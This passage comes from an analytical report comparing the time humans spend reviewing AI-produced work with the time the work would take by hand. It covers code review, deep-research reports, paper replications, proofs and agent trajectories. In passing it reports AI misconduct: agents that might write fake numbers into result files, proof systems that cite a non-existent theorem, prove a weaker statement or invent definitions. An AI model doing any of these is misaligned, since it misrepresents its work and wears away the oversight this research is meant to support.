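Time measured from the first human review excludes the initial queue, so it is a better measure than the time from opening to merging, but it still includes nights, meetings and the author's own revisions. He et al. suggest that reviewers engaged more with the AI-written changes, since the extra comments didn't lead to extra rounds of revision. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. Neither result measures how long reviewers spent reading.

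Active reading time per change may have fallen at this company while the elapsed time rose. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so the number of changes per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a human-written review comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before. If reviewers read less before approving silently than before commenting, the average change got less human attention than it used to.

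Meta's figures suggest similar pressure on reviewers. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that lines per change rose by 105.9% in a year and changes per developer by 51%. Together, these increases suggest that each developer now submits about 3.1 times as much code, which would take about 3.1 times as long to review at a constant reading speed.

The company responded with a system that automatically approves some low-risk changes. Adams and colleagues say it cut the median "diff review wall time" by 35% compared with human-reviewed changes. This measure covers the time changes spend "waiting for and undergoing review", and they don't separate the two or give either in minutes. They also say the median time to close fell by over 330%, but a duration can't fall by more than 100%.

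*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a figure from Google that comes closer to active time, an average of about 60 minutes of "active shepherding" per change between sending it for review and submitting it. But this sounds like the work the change's author does to answer comments and make corrections, so it probably doesn't measure how long the reviewer spent judging the code. The figure also covers Google's changes in general, not specifically those written by agents.

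The best evidence that AI-written code adds to reviewers' work comes from two randomised trials at Meta in late 2024, described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025). When a reviewer left a comment, an AI model wrote a patch to address it. In one trial, reviewers who could see these patches took longer than a control group without them, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the AI's code as well as their colleague's. In the other trial, Meta collapsed the patches on the reviewer's screen and left the code's author to check them, and the slowdown in reviews disappeared.

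*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers, who ranked eight review activities by how much time each takes, with first place taking the most, separately for human-written and AI-written changes. Writing feedback moved down the list for AI-written changes, from an average rank of about 5.3 to 6.1, while working through difficult logic stayed near the top. These rankings don't measure whether total review time went up or down. None of these studies reports how many minutes reviewers at a working company spend actively reading AI-written changes, which is the figure needed to calculate the ratio of review time to work time.

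### Estimating how long a change would have taken by hand

Even a company that measured reading time perfectly wouldn't know how long the agent's changes would have taken to write by hand. One solution is to have an AI model estimate this. METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 records of its own staff working with a coding agent, using a model to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. Dividing those estimates by the time people actually spent gave time savings factors of about 1.5 to 13 for the seven people involved.

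Epoch AI adapted the method to 7,524 changes merged into Codex's public repository between April 2025 and June 2026. For each change, three AI models read the title and description, the number of lines changed in each file, the commit messages and a sample of the code. Epoch AI told them to estimate how long a competent engineer who already knows the project would take to understand the relevant code and to design, write, test and debug the change, leaving out meetings and waiting for reviews. Each model went through the steps and then estimated a single total instead of adding them up, to avoid counting overlapping work twice. Epoch AI used the median of the three totals.

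The assumption that the engineer knows the project suits a review-to-task ratio, because the reviewers are often maintainers who know it too.

The models' estimates agreed closely on which changes were bigger jobs but much less on how long they would take. For the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If a change takes half an hour to review, and one model estimates two hours of work while another estimates five, the ratio of review time to work time is 0.25 or 0.10, depending on which is right. Epoch AI repeated the exercise on 20 changes with more reasoning, and the median estimate moved by about 10%. Letting the models read the whole change and search the files made almost no further difference. Epoch AI had no timed work to check the estimates against. In METR's original version, the models' estimates were within a factor of two or three of human estimates, but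 those models could read full records of the work.

Another problem is that the models estimate the time to reproduce the exact change that was merged. If an agent wrote 300 lines to fix something that a person would have fixed in 40, the estimate covers all 300, and the ratio comes out too low. Epoch AI similarly points out that engineers without AI would build less or build differently, so the estimates give only an upper bound on the time saved. The method also covers only merged changes, but reviewers spend time on rejected changes too. A team that divided all its review hours by the task time of its merged changes would get a ratio that is too high.

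Still, the estimates give a rough sense of how much review these engineers' output might need. Epoch AI added up each core contributor's estimated hours by day. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced code that would have taken an engineer at least 24 hours without AI on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. At GDPval's ratio of 0.27, a colleague would need about six and a half hours to review 24 hours' worth of code. At a ratio of 0.10, the review would take about 2.4 hours.

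## How long does it take to judge research reports, replicated papers and proofs?

Experts took 1.5 hours on average to rate a research report written by an AI system, but nobody measured how long a person would need to write one. For attempts to replicate machine-learning papers, rough figures for both times are consistent with a ratio of grading time to working time from about 0.1 to well above 1. For answers to research problems in mathematics, one expert's reading took at most about three quarters of a day on average. The problems had taken mathematicians from a few hours to several months, so the ratio could be as high as 1.7 for the quickest and is below 0.01 for the slowest.

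### Research reports

Several AI companies offer "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested such systems on 50 assignments in 13 fields. Experts created the assignments by rewriting difficult exam questions as requests for reports. A model judge scores the reports on 101 rubric items, and another automated step looks up the cited sources.

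To check whether the model judge agreed with people, Han and colleagues had experts rate 45 reports, three for each of 15 assignments. Two experts in the subject, with at least a master's degree or similar experience, read each report and gave it a single score from 1 to 5 instead of filling in the 101 rubric items. Each rating took 1.5 hours on average, so all 90 took about 135 hours.

The subject matter explains some of that time. One assignment is to write a report on value iteration, a method for planning under uncertainty. Han and colleagues gave their model judge a list of 12 things a good answer should contain, including a proof that the method converges, a case where it doesn't, and examples detailed enough for someone else to rerun. An expert grading carefully has to follow the proof and work through the counterexample.

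But the experts can't also have checked every fact. People who went through two of the reports sentence by sentence extracted 728 claims, an average of 364 per report. In 90 minutes, an expert would have about 15 seconds to read and check each claim.

Ranking reports took much less time than scoring them did in *DEER*. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports on the same question. When they also rated each report's relevance and completeness and checked the citations for five to eight of its main claims, the three reports took 90 minutes.

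| Job | Time per report |
|---|---|
| Rank three reports | 15–17 min |
| Rank three reports, rate each one and check some citations | 30 min |
| Give one report an overall score (*DEER*) | 90 min |

The longer version added about 14 minutes per report. If all of that time went to checking citations, each claim took two to three minutes. If half of the 364 claims in a *DEER* report needed checking against a source, at two minutes each, the checking would take six hours, four times as long as the experts spent on the whole report.

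Even a claim-by-claim check may be unreliable. *DeepFact* (2026) had experts with PhD-level training check 40 claims per report, on questions from areas where they had published research. They judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. So an expert might spend six hours checking the citations thoroughly and still miss many errors in the report.

Grading against a long rubric would take a person hours too. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a model judge to grade reports on 144 assignments against 44,102 criteria, or about 306 per report. If an expert spent 30 seconds on each criterion, one report would take about two and a half hours. Grading one report from each of the benchmark's 16 research agents on every assignment would take almost 5,900 hours.

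None of these studies gives the time a person would take to write the report. GDPval's tasks came from work that professionals had already done, so the professionals could say how long it took. *DEER*'s assignments began as exam questions, so there was no earlier work to base an estimate on. If an expert would need two working days to write one of the reports, the ratio of the 90-minute review to the writing time is 0.09. If the expert would need only four hours, the ratio is 0.38. A person might also write a shorter report with fewer claims to check, in which case the ratio would compare the time to review one document with the time to write a different one.

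### Replicated papers

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but it isn't allowed to look at their code. It has to write its own, along with a script that reruns everything. The researchers then run that script on a fresh machine, which helps graders distinguish real results from numbers the agent wrote into a file.

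The researchers developed a tree-shaped rubric for each paper with one of its authors. The top requirement is that the attempt reproduce the paper's core contributions. This splits into individual contributions, then into methods and experiments, and so on until each requirement is small enough to grade as pass or fail. For a paper on reinforcement learning, one of these smallest requirements is that the code rescale each reward to between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round down.

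Graders judge only the final requirements. Some are met if the code is correct, some if it ran, and some if the results match the paper's. Each branch of the tree then gets the weighted average of the scores below it. If a branch with a weight of 3 scores 50% and a branch beside it with a weight of 1 scores 100%, the requirement above them scores 62.5%.

The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 final requirements, an average of 416 per paper. Starace and colleagues kept splitting requirements until they thought an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, an average paper's requirements would take 104 hours to check. In early trials, an expert took "tens of hours" to grade one attempt. But to estimate the cost of human grading, the researchers assume only 12 hours per paper, which allows 1.7 minutes per requirement. Grading for 40 hours would allow 5.8 minutes.

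The papers' rubrics in this set vary widely in size, from 69 to 1,963 final requirements, with a median of 192. The largest probably wouldn't take 28 times as long to grade as the smallest, because 1,815 of its requirements are about whether particular experiments ran. A grader could settle many of those with one look at a log file.

Creating each rubric and its clarifications also took many tens of hours. The researchers ran 646 attempts, about 32 per paper, so a 60-hour rubric would add less than two hours per attempt. Someone judging only one attempt would have to spend the full 60 hours on the rubric, which might be longer than the grading takes. At 12 hours per attempt, experts would have needed about 7,750 hours to grade all 646, or nearly four years of full-time work for one person. The researchers used a model judge, which is cheaper than an expert but less accurate.

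For the other half of the ratio, Starace and colleagues hired eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. They collected three independent attempts at each of four papers. People worked part-time over a period of up to four weeks, and after the first week only the best attempt at each paper continued. One of those ended at 24 hours. On the other three papers, the best attempts scored an average of 41.4% after 48 hours of work. (The best agent in the main experiment averaged 21.0% over all 20 papers, but that was in April 2025 and is only of historical interest now.)

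Nobody finished in 48 hours, so dividing the 12 to 40 hours of grading by 48 hours of work, which gives 0.25 to 0.83, compares the time needed to grade an attempt with the time needed to get less than halfway. If the participants had kept scoring at the same rate, a full replication would have taken them about 116 hours. The researchers estimate only that a replication takes an expert at least several days. That minimum is 24 hours if "several days" means three eight-hour days.

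| Grading time | Ratio if replication takes 24 hours | 48 hours | 116 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 20 hours | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 40 hours | 1.67 | 0.83 | 0.34 |

The 24-hour column is almost certainly wrong for the three papers, because the best people hadn't reached halfway after 48 hours. The 116 hours is little better than a guess, because the rubric weights requirements by importance, not difficulty, and the missing 59% could take much more or much less time than the first 41%.

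The 48 hours are also an imperfect measure of task time. They include time when participants' computers ran experiments unattended, which makes H too long. Participants could also use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which makes H too short as an estimate of the time they would need without AI. The 48 hours also come from the best of three attempts, and an ordinary expert might need longer to get as far.

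Better attempts may take longer to grade than the times in the table, as with the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. The replications that people graded were partial, and when an experiment is missing, a grader can mark every requirement that depends on it as failed within seconds.

Smaller pieces of research code take far less time to grade. *LMR-BENCH* (2025), which tests agents on reproducing language-model research, estimates that one code evaluation takes about ten minutes, including a brief written justification. Its figure of about five hours per paper is the time experts spent annotating a paper for the benchmark, not the time a person would need to do the agent's task, so the two figures don't give a ratio of grading time to working time.

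### Mathematical proofs

The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have not yet published. The first round, in February 2026, was open to anyone, and people discussed the answers on a message board. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found that some answers were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". The organisers recruited referees for the second round.

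In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten problems. A technical fault stopped one system from answering one problem, which left 39 answers of up to 12 pages each. Thirty mathematicians, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days in June to grade them. Two or three referees read each answer without knowing which system had written it, and gave it one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. A mathematical error called for only minor revisions if the referee judged that a specialist could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction.

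The organisers published the meeting's dates but not the hours each referee spent, so the dates give only an upper bound on grading time. Thirty people for two days is 60 expert-days, or about 1.5 per answer. Two or three referees read each answer, which makes 78 to 117 readings, so the average reading took at most half to three quarters of a day.

This assumes that all the referees attended both days, spent all their time grading, and did no grading before or after the meeting. The last assumption could be wrong because the grading period ran for another three days, though the editors also had to turn the reports into verdicts during that time. The first two assumptions make the bound too high. For example, the referees of one answer spent a lot of time working out how to close a gap in the proof rather than grading it.

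Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* contrasts the two-day meeting with the half a year or more it takes to review a typical proof. Most of that time is presumably spent waiting, as it is for code changes. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told the magazine that grading an AI's answer is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

Some answers must have taken far less time to judge than the average. One answer to a geometry problem has two false inequalities on its first page. Another cites a paper for a theorem that would settle the same problem almost immediately, but the paper contains no such theorem, and all three referees noticed.

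Other answers needed close reading. One, on a problem about random processes, applies a known result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere. The organisers note that a non-expert would have trouble finding this error. Correct answers can also be slow to judge. One referee found nothing mathematically wrong with a correct answer but still called it "quite difficult to check line-by-line", because the technical arguments were tangled together without explanation.

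The task times come from the people who contributed the problems, whom the organisers asked to estimate the difficulty, for instance by giving the time it took to solve them. Six of the ten statements contain a usable figure. Each ratio in the table is three quarters of a day, the top of the range for an average reading, divided by one of these figures. The ratios assume five working days in a week and 21 in a month, and use the midpoint of any range.

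| Problem | Time to solve it | Working days | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | 3–4 hours | 0.44 | 1.7 |
| Metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of the author's working time | 3.3 | 0.23 |
| Computability theory | Several days (taken as four) | 4 | 0.19 |
| Von Neumann algebras | 2–3 weeks (estimated for a graduate student) | 12.5 | 0.06 |
| Stochastic equations | 4–5 weeks | 22.5 | 0.03 |
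| Lattice theory | 4–5 months | 95 | 0.008 |

The mean of these six ratios is 0.37, but the ratio of mean grading time to mean solving time is 0.03. The two figures differ so much because the lattice problem accounts for more than two thirds of the total solving time. The time needed to read a proof of at most 12 pages is limited, but finding one can take any amount of time.

The ratio of 1.7 is probably far too high. The people who wrote the topology problem spent two or three hours trying to prove something false, then immediately found a counterexample. A specialist should need less time to check such a counterexample than the average reading takes. The lowest ratios may also be too high, because several people worked on the problems about lattices and stochastic equations, and the table counts only one person's time.

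All these times come from solvers who succeeded, and depend heavily on what those solvers already knew. One referee thought an expert familiar with certain earlier papers could have solved the computability problem in a few hours instead of several days.

The most extreme case, which the table omits, is a problem about paper Möbius bands. Its author, Richard Schwartz, had spent about four years, on and off, proving a closely related result. He expected that a good graduate student who knew that proof would solve the new problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might work on it for years. Three of the AI systems solved it by adapting his published proof. Reviewing their answers might take a substantial fraction of the time a student with the same paper would need to solve the problem, but it takes a negligible fraction of the four years Schwartz spent on the original proof.

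A referee of the answer to the problem about von Neumann algebras also estimated how long a repair would take. The referee thought that the approach was right, but that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite the proof. That is at least two and a half times the upper bound for the average reading time.

First Proof (2026) held a third round in October with five systems, and 30 reviewers again met for two days. The best system solved nine of the ten problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry declined to answer five. If the other four systems answered everything, there were 45 answers and at most 1.3 expert-days for each. This is down from 1.5 because more answers had to fit into the same two days, and doesn't mean that the reviewers read faster.

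This time a wrong answer could lose points, which gave systems a reason to leave a problem blank. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this makes the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation. A proof with one subtle error can take a referee as long to read as a correct one, without providing a solution.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can avoid much of this reading if the proof is written in Lean, a language whose proof-checking program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. Other tools can list every assumption the proof depends on. People still have to check that the formal statement, including its definitions, matches the original problem.

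The largest example so far is a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model Claude and released it in November 2026. At the 200 lines an hour recommended for reviewing ordinary code, one person would need 85,000 hours to read it, or more than 40 years of full-time work. Lean's community certified it the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

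People could do their part this quickly because much of it was already done. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) explains that mathematicians had settled the formal statement in public before the proof existed. Afterwards they had to confirm, using software, that the new proof reached exactly that statement. They didn't have to understand why the proof worked, and no complete human-readable version existed at that point. The first guides for human readers reduced the central inequality to a list of hypotheses without proving them.

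This case gives no ratio of grading time to working time, because a day is elapsed time, not hours of labour, and nobody has ever proved the Riemann hypothesis by hand. But it does show that with Lean, the time people spend confirming correctness depends on the length and difficulty of the statement, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. A version with only 76,000 lines appeared five days after the first. Reading it at the same speed would take about 380 hours, less than a two-hundredth of the time for the original, but people would still have to check the same statement.

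First Proof's rejected answers suggest which errors Lean would catch. It would reject the step that treats an almost-everywhere result as if it held everywhere. The non-existent theorem would need its own proof or would appear in the list of assumptions. But one system answered the geometry problem by proving a different, weaker theorem, and another invented its own definition of a central concept in the problem about von Neumann algebras. Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so a person has to notice these errors.

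Referees also do work besides checking correctness. They complained that several answers to the Möbius band problem used ideas and even notation from Schwartz's paper without proper credit, and they marked answers down for confusing explanations. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* divides refereeing into five functions, of which a proof assistant such as Lean performs one and part of a second. A journal that wants the rest still needs people to spend time on them, even if the computer has checked every line.

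Checking formal statements is a substantial job when there are hundreds of them. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results, about 156, came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the 372 proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

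If each check took an hour, one specialist would need about four weeks to check the 156 formal statements. The other 216 results need ordinary refereeing, which could take up to 324 expert-days at First Proof's upper bound of 1.5 expert-days per answer, and more if the proofs are longer than 12 pages.

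## How long does it take to read an agent's full record of steps?

In the few studies that give a time, a person takes roughly half an hour to read an agent's trajectory closely enough to find its errors. Many of the tasks in those studies would take a person less time than that, so the review often takes longer than the task itself. Judging only whether the agent succeeded at the same tasks is much faster, and someone with an answer key can often do it in seconds.

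### What makes a trajectory long

A trajectory includes whatever the agent's tools returned, such as web pages, files and error messages, so its length depends heavily on what the agent did. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified and counted the tokens they used (a token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word). A model's highest token count on a task was typically twice its lowest, and some runs on the same task differed by a factor of 30.

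Developers' estimates of how long each fix would take a person correlated only weakly with token use (rank correlation 0.32). About 11% of the fixes rated at more than an hour used fewer tokens than the average fix rated at under 15 minutes. In runs that used more tokens, agents more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. Models used more tokens on tasks that none of them could solve than on tasks that all of them could, so a failed attempt may give the reviewer more to read than a successful one.

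Token counts exaggerate differences in reading time, because the agent resends its whole history to the model at every step, so early text is counted many times. If each step adds the same amount of text, token use grows with the square of the number of steps, and a 30-fold difference in tokens means a trajectory about 5.5 times as long. The record for the same bug fix could still take 55 minutes to read instead of ten, with no change in the task time.

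### Thirty minutes or 110 minutes

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a set of 148 trajectories from the company Patronus AI, provides the most detailed reading times. About four fifths of the trajectories come from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that usually require searching the web and have one short answer. The rest come from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of relatively easy bug fixes. The raw files average about 287,000 tokens for GAIA and 617,000 for SWE-bench Lite.

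Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging went through the steps in order. For each error, they recorded the location, type, evidence, severity and a description. They also rated each trajectory on reliability, security, planning and instruction following. The finished set contains 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per trajectory.

Deshpande and colleagues report 30 to 40 minutes per trajectory in their paper's ethics statement, but the company's post, *Introducing TRAIL*, gives 110 minutes. An appendix to the paper explains most of the difference. Annotators took an average of 30 minutes for a web question and 40 for a bug fix, and machine-learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds. The appendix says that verification "added 20 minutes", for totals of about 110 and 120. Those totals are correct only if each round took 20 minutes (30 + 4 × 20 = 110),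 which the paper doesn't state. It reports the results of the checks for only 63 trajectories, so some may have had less checking.

The 30 to 40 minutes are the better measure of review time, R, because they cover one person diagnosing one episode. The other 80 minutes went into making the labels reliable enough for a benchmark. A developer who wants to know why an agent failed wouldn't normally run four rounds of checks.

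Even 40 minutes is far too short to read all 617,000 tokens, which would take about 31 hours at 250 words a minute. The raw files probably repeat a lot of text, since logs like these usually store the earlier messages again at each step. The annotators presumably skimmed long tool outputs, and they didn't check facts outside the trajectory, which Deshpande and colleagues say would have taken longer.

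In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts diagnosed 184 failed runs by teams of agents on questions from GAIA and a similar benchmark. Besides reading the trajectory, they visited any website where an agent had failed to find something, to see whether the information was there. They spent 84.3 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run.

These experts had to name only the earliest decisive error in each run. An error is decisive if correcting that step, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have made the run succeed. To find it, the experts had to work out what would have happened if a step had been correct, which may be why looking for one error took nearly as long as listing all of them did in *TRAIL*. The average of 27 minutes is probably low for runs of this kind, because the researchers left out many GAIA runs whose logs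 were too long and complex to annotate.

### When diagnosis takes longer than the task

None of these studies timed people on the underlying tasks, but other sources give approximate task times. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, report that people typically take 6 minutes for the simplest questions and 17 for the hardest. For the bug fixes, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives developers' estimates, which put fewer than 10% of the SWE-bench Lite issues at more than an hour. Dividing *TRAIL*'s reading times by task times in these ranges gives the following ratios:

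| Task | Task time (H) | R/H for one reading (author's calculation) | R/H including four rounds of checks (author's calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest web questions | 6 min | 5.0 | 18 |
| Hardest web questions | 17 min | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Short bug fix | 15 min | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| Medium bug fix | 40 min | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Long bug fix | 60 min | 0.67 | 2.0 |

The table uses a reading time of 30 minutes for every web question and 40 minutes for every bug fix. Trajectories for harder tasks are somewhat longer on average, so the ratios probably vary less than the table shows. The bug-fix ratios may also be too high. According to Epoch AI, METR found the developers' time estimates for SWE-bench Verified too optimistic, and the estimates for SWE-bench Lite come from the same exercise.

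Judging only whether the final answer is correct takes almost no time. The answer to a GAIA question is a number or a few words, so a grader with the answer key doesn't need to read the trajectory. If checking the answer against the key takes 15 seconds, the ratio of grading time to work time for a six-minute question is 0.04, compared with 5.0 for the diagnosis.

Diagnosis also covers faults that a grader could ignore when giving only a verdict. Of the 841 errors in *TRAIL*, 353 were formatting errors or failures to follow instructions. In one case, the agent meant to print the first 20 lines of a list of files but printed the first 20 characters. The researchers had also given the coding agent extra rules, such as limits on output length, partly to provoke errors, so its trajectories probably contained more to write down than ordinary ones.

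The ratio of reading time to task time should fall for longer tasks, unless the trajectories grow as fast as the task times. If someone could diagnose an agent's attempt at an eight-hour task in 40 minutes, the ratio would be 0.08. But agents may take many more steps on a task that long, and none of these studies reports how long it takes to read such an attempt.

### Checking errors that a model has already flagged

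*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports shorter times for an easier job. It used trajectories from τ-bench, in which an agent handles a simulated customer's request to a shop, and DA-Code, in which an agent writes code to analyse data. Model judges examined each step and flagged possible errors, with an explanation for each. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, then marked each flag as correct, correctly located but badly explained, or mistaken. This took about 20 minutes per customer-service trajectory and 30 per data-analysis trajectory.

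These annotators didn't have to look for errors that the models had missed. Suppose a trajectory has 50 steps and five errors, and a model flags four of the errors plus one harmless step. Someone checking the flags has to judge only the five flagged steps, reading the others as needed for context, while someone working unaided has to judge all 50. The checker can finish without noticing the fifth error, and checking time depends more on the number of flags than on the number of errors.

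Pisupati and colleagues also left out any trajectory in which no model had flagged anything, because reviewing those would have meant doing the original, more cumbersome evaluation. The 20 and 30 minutes therefore measure how long it takes to check whether a judge's complaints are right, and are a poor guide to how long it takes to be confident that a trajectory has no other errors. But the times also include reading the judges' explanations, which someone working alone wouldn't have to do.

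The paper's description of the two benchmarks gives no human task times, so the ratio of grading time to task time can't be calculated from it. If a shop employee could handle one of the customer requests in ten minutes, even this lighter check would take twice as long as the task.

In their introduction, Pisupati and colleagues also say it takes about two hours to annotate a SWE-bench trajectory and about one hour for an engineer to do the task, a ratio of 2.0. But the two hours come from *TRAIL* and include the four rounds of checks. Counting only one person's reading time, the ratio for a one-hour fix would be 0.67.

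### Summaries and draft labels written by models

Several projects from 2026 use models to reduce the reading, but none of their descriptions includes a timed comparison with people working unaided.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this question, because it reports how long annotators took with the help of a model's summaries. Twenty-two graduate students in computer science looked for the earliest uncorrected decisive error in failed trajectories that averaged 156 steps. To help the students navigate, a model wrote factual summaries of what the agents had done, without saying what had gone wrong. The students had to base their answers on the original record. Each annotation typically took 30 to 40 minutes, or roughly 670 to 900 hours for the 1,343 annotations in the main round.

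One of the trajectories shows how much work a summary leaves to the reader. An agent was planning a three-day trip on a budget of $1,200. At step 73 of 223, it recorded nightly room prices as if they covered both nights. It later checked the budget several times and corrected a different mistake, but kept the price of the chosen room at $317 instead of $634. With flights at $596, the room and flights alone came to $1,230, which was over budget. The final itinerary gives no room price, so the error isn't visible there. A summary could direct a reader to the step where the agent recorded the prices, but the reader would still have to realise that they were per night.

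The trajectories in *LongRCA Bench* had about seven times as many steps as the failed runs that took 27 minutes each, but took at most one and a half times as long to annotate. The summaries may be part of the reason, but the two projects also count steps differently, and the 27 minutes may include time the experts spent discussing and rechecking each other's answers. Measuring how much time the summaries saved would require a group of students who worked without them.

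Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,794 trajectories of coding agents working through a command line, with more than 63,000 steps in total. They judged that labelling them entirely by hand would be too expensive, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 draft labels for each trajectory, with supporting evidence. Two people then reviewed the complete trajectory, checked the evidence and decided on the final labels. Their description of this process doesn't include how long it took.

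If reading a trajectory takes 25 minutes and writing up the errors takes 10, a perfect draft that removes all the writing but none of the reading saves 29% of the time. The draft might also speed up the reading by showing people where to look. But even though half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, the reviewers still had to follow each run to the end to see whether the agent recovered.

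Other projects reduce how much people have to read. *SearchAuditor* (2026) covers failed searches whose records average 65,100 tokens. A model first proposed a few regions where the error might be, then one annotator checked each proposal and could move or reject it. Reading an average record in full would take more than three hours at 250 words a minute, and the paper calls unguided reading "prohibitively slow". Its description of the workflow doesn't give a time for guided reading.

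*ReCast* (2026) had three models vote on which step caused each of 1,496 failures, and people reviewed only the 384 cases without a majority. At half an hour each, that would take 192 hours instead of 748. Nobody had to read the other 1,112 trajectories, so the saving is worthwhile only if the models are usually right when they agree. They may not be, since the best automatic method in *LongRCA Bench* found the exact step in only 24% of cases, though human annotators also often disagreed with each other.

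In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a model did all the annotation, so nobody spent time reading records to label them. The model completed 96 records before the study's budget ran out, and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of them. The annotation tool in *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) has a model label a run in three to five seconds before a person labels it, but that figure doesn't measure how much time the person saves.

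Machine-written draft labels have saved time in other kinds of annotation. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) found that people labelling videos took 146 seconds on average with drafts and 190 without, a saving of 23%. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) found only a small saving when people labelled the meanings of sentences. Trajectories are much longer than these videos and sentences, so the savings could be quite different. If drafts did save 23% of a 40-minute reading, the review would take 31 minutes, about twice as long as a 15-minute bug fix.

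## Why do the ratios differ so much?

Task length accounts for most of the variation in the ratios. Published task times run from six minutes to several months, while most review times fall between ten minutes and a working day. Much of the remaining variation is probably due to what the graders had to decide and how good the work was, but the evidence for this comes almost entirely from comparing studies that differ in many ways at once.

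In the table, a blank cell means that the study gives no figure.

| Work judged | Review time (R) | Task time (H) | R/H | Source of the times | What the grader decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office deliverables (GDPval) | 109 min | 404 min | 0.27 | R logged; H self-reported, then checked | Which deliverable is better |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 11.4 min | 28.9 h | 0.007 | R an average under a 20-minute cap; H self-reported | Whether a client would accept it |
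| Banking tasks (BankerToolBench) | | 5 h | | H from bankers who did the tasks | About 150 pass-or-fail criteria |
| Audit workpapers (FinancialAuditBench) | | 2–12 h | | H estimated | Rubric criteria |
| Small open-source fixes (METR, 2026) | | | | Both self-reported but unpublished | Whether to merge |
| Pairs of agent-testing programs (AWS AI Labs) | 68 min per pair | | | R an average, with suggested times | Which of the two is better |
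| Research reports (DEER) | 90 min | | | R a reported average | One score from 1 to 5 |
| Replicated papers (PaperBench) | 12–40 h | 24–116 h | 0.10–1.67 | Both rough estimates | About 416 pass-or-fail requirements |
| Proofs (First Proof) | up to 6 h | 3.5 h to 95 days | up to 1.7 for the shortest, 0.008 for the longest | R bounded by the meeting's dates; H estimated by the problems' authors | One of four ratings |
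| Records of web searches (TRAIL) | 30 min | 6–17 min | 1.8–5.0 | R a reported average; H from another study | Every error |
| Records of bug fixes (TRAIL) | 40 min | 15–60 min | 0.67–2.7 | R a reported average; H estimated by developers | Every error |
| Records of failed team runs | 27 min | | | R is total hours divided by runs | The earliest decisive error |
| Records of long failed runs (LongRCA Bench) | 30–40 min | | | R a typical time, with model-written summaries | The earliest uncorrected decisive error |
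| Records with flagged errors (Counsel) | 20–30 min | | | R a reported average | Whether each flag is right |

The table leaves out repair times, such as the 42 minutes per code change that METR estimated in 2025, because they measure time spent fixing the work rather than grading it.

The highest ratio, 5.0 for the simplest web questions, is about 760 times the lowest, 0.007 for freelance projects. Most of that gap comes from task times, which differ by a factor of 289, while review times differ by a factor of only 2.6. Review time matters more in the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's ratio is about 41 times higher, partly because its tasks are 4.3 times shorter, but more because its reviews took 9.6 times as long.

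### What the grader has to decide

Diagnosis, which means finding every error, has the highest ratios because researchers have mostly timed it on short tasks. The diagnoses in the table took 27 to 40 minutes, less than the 109 minutes for GDPval's verdicts.

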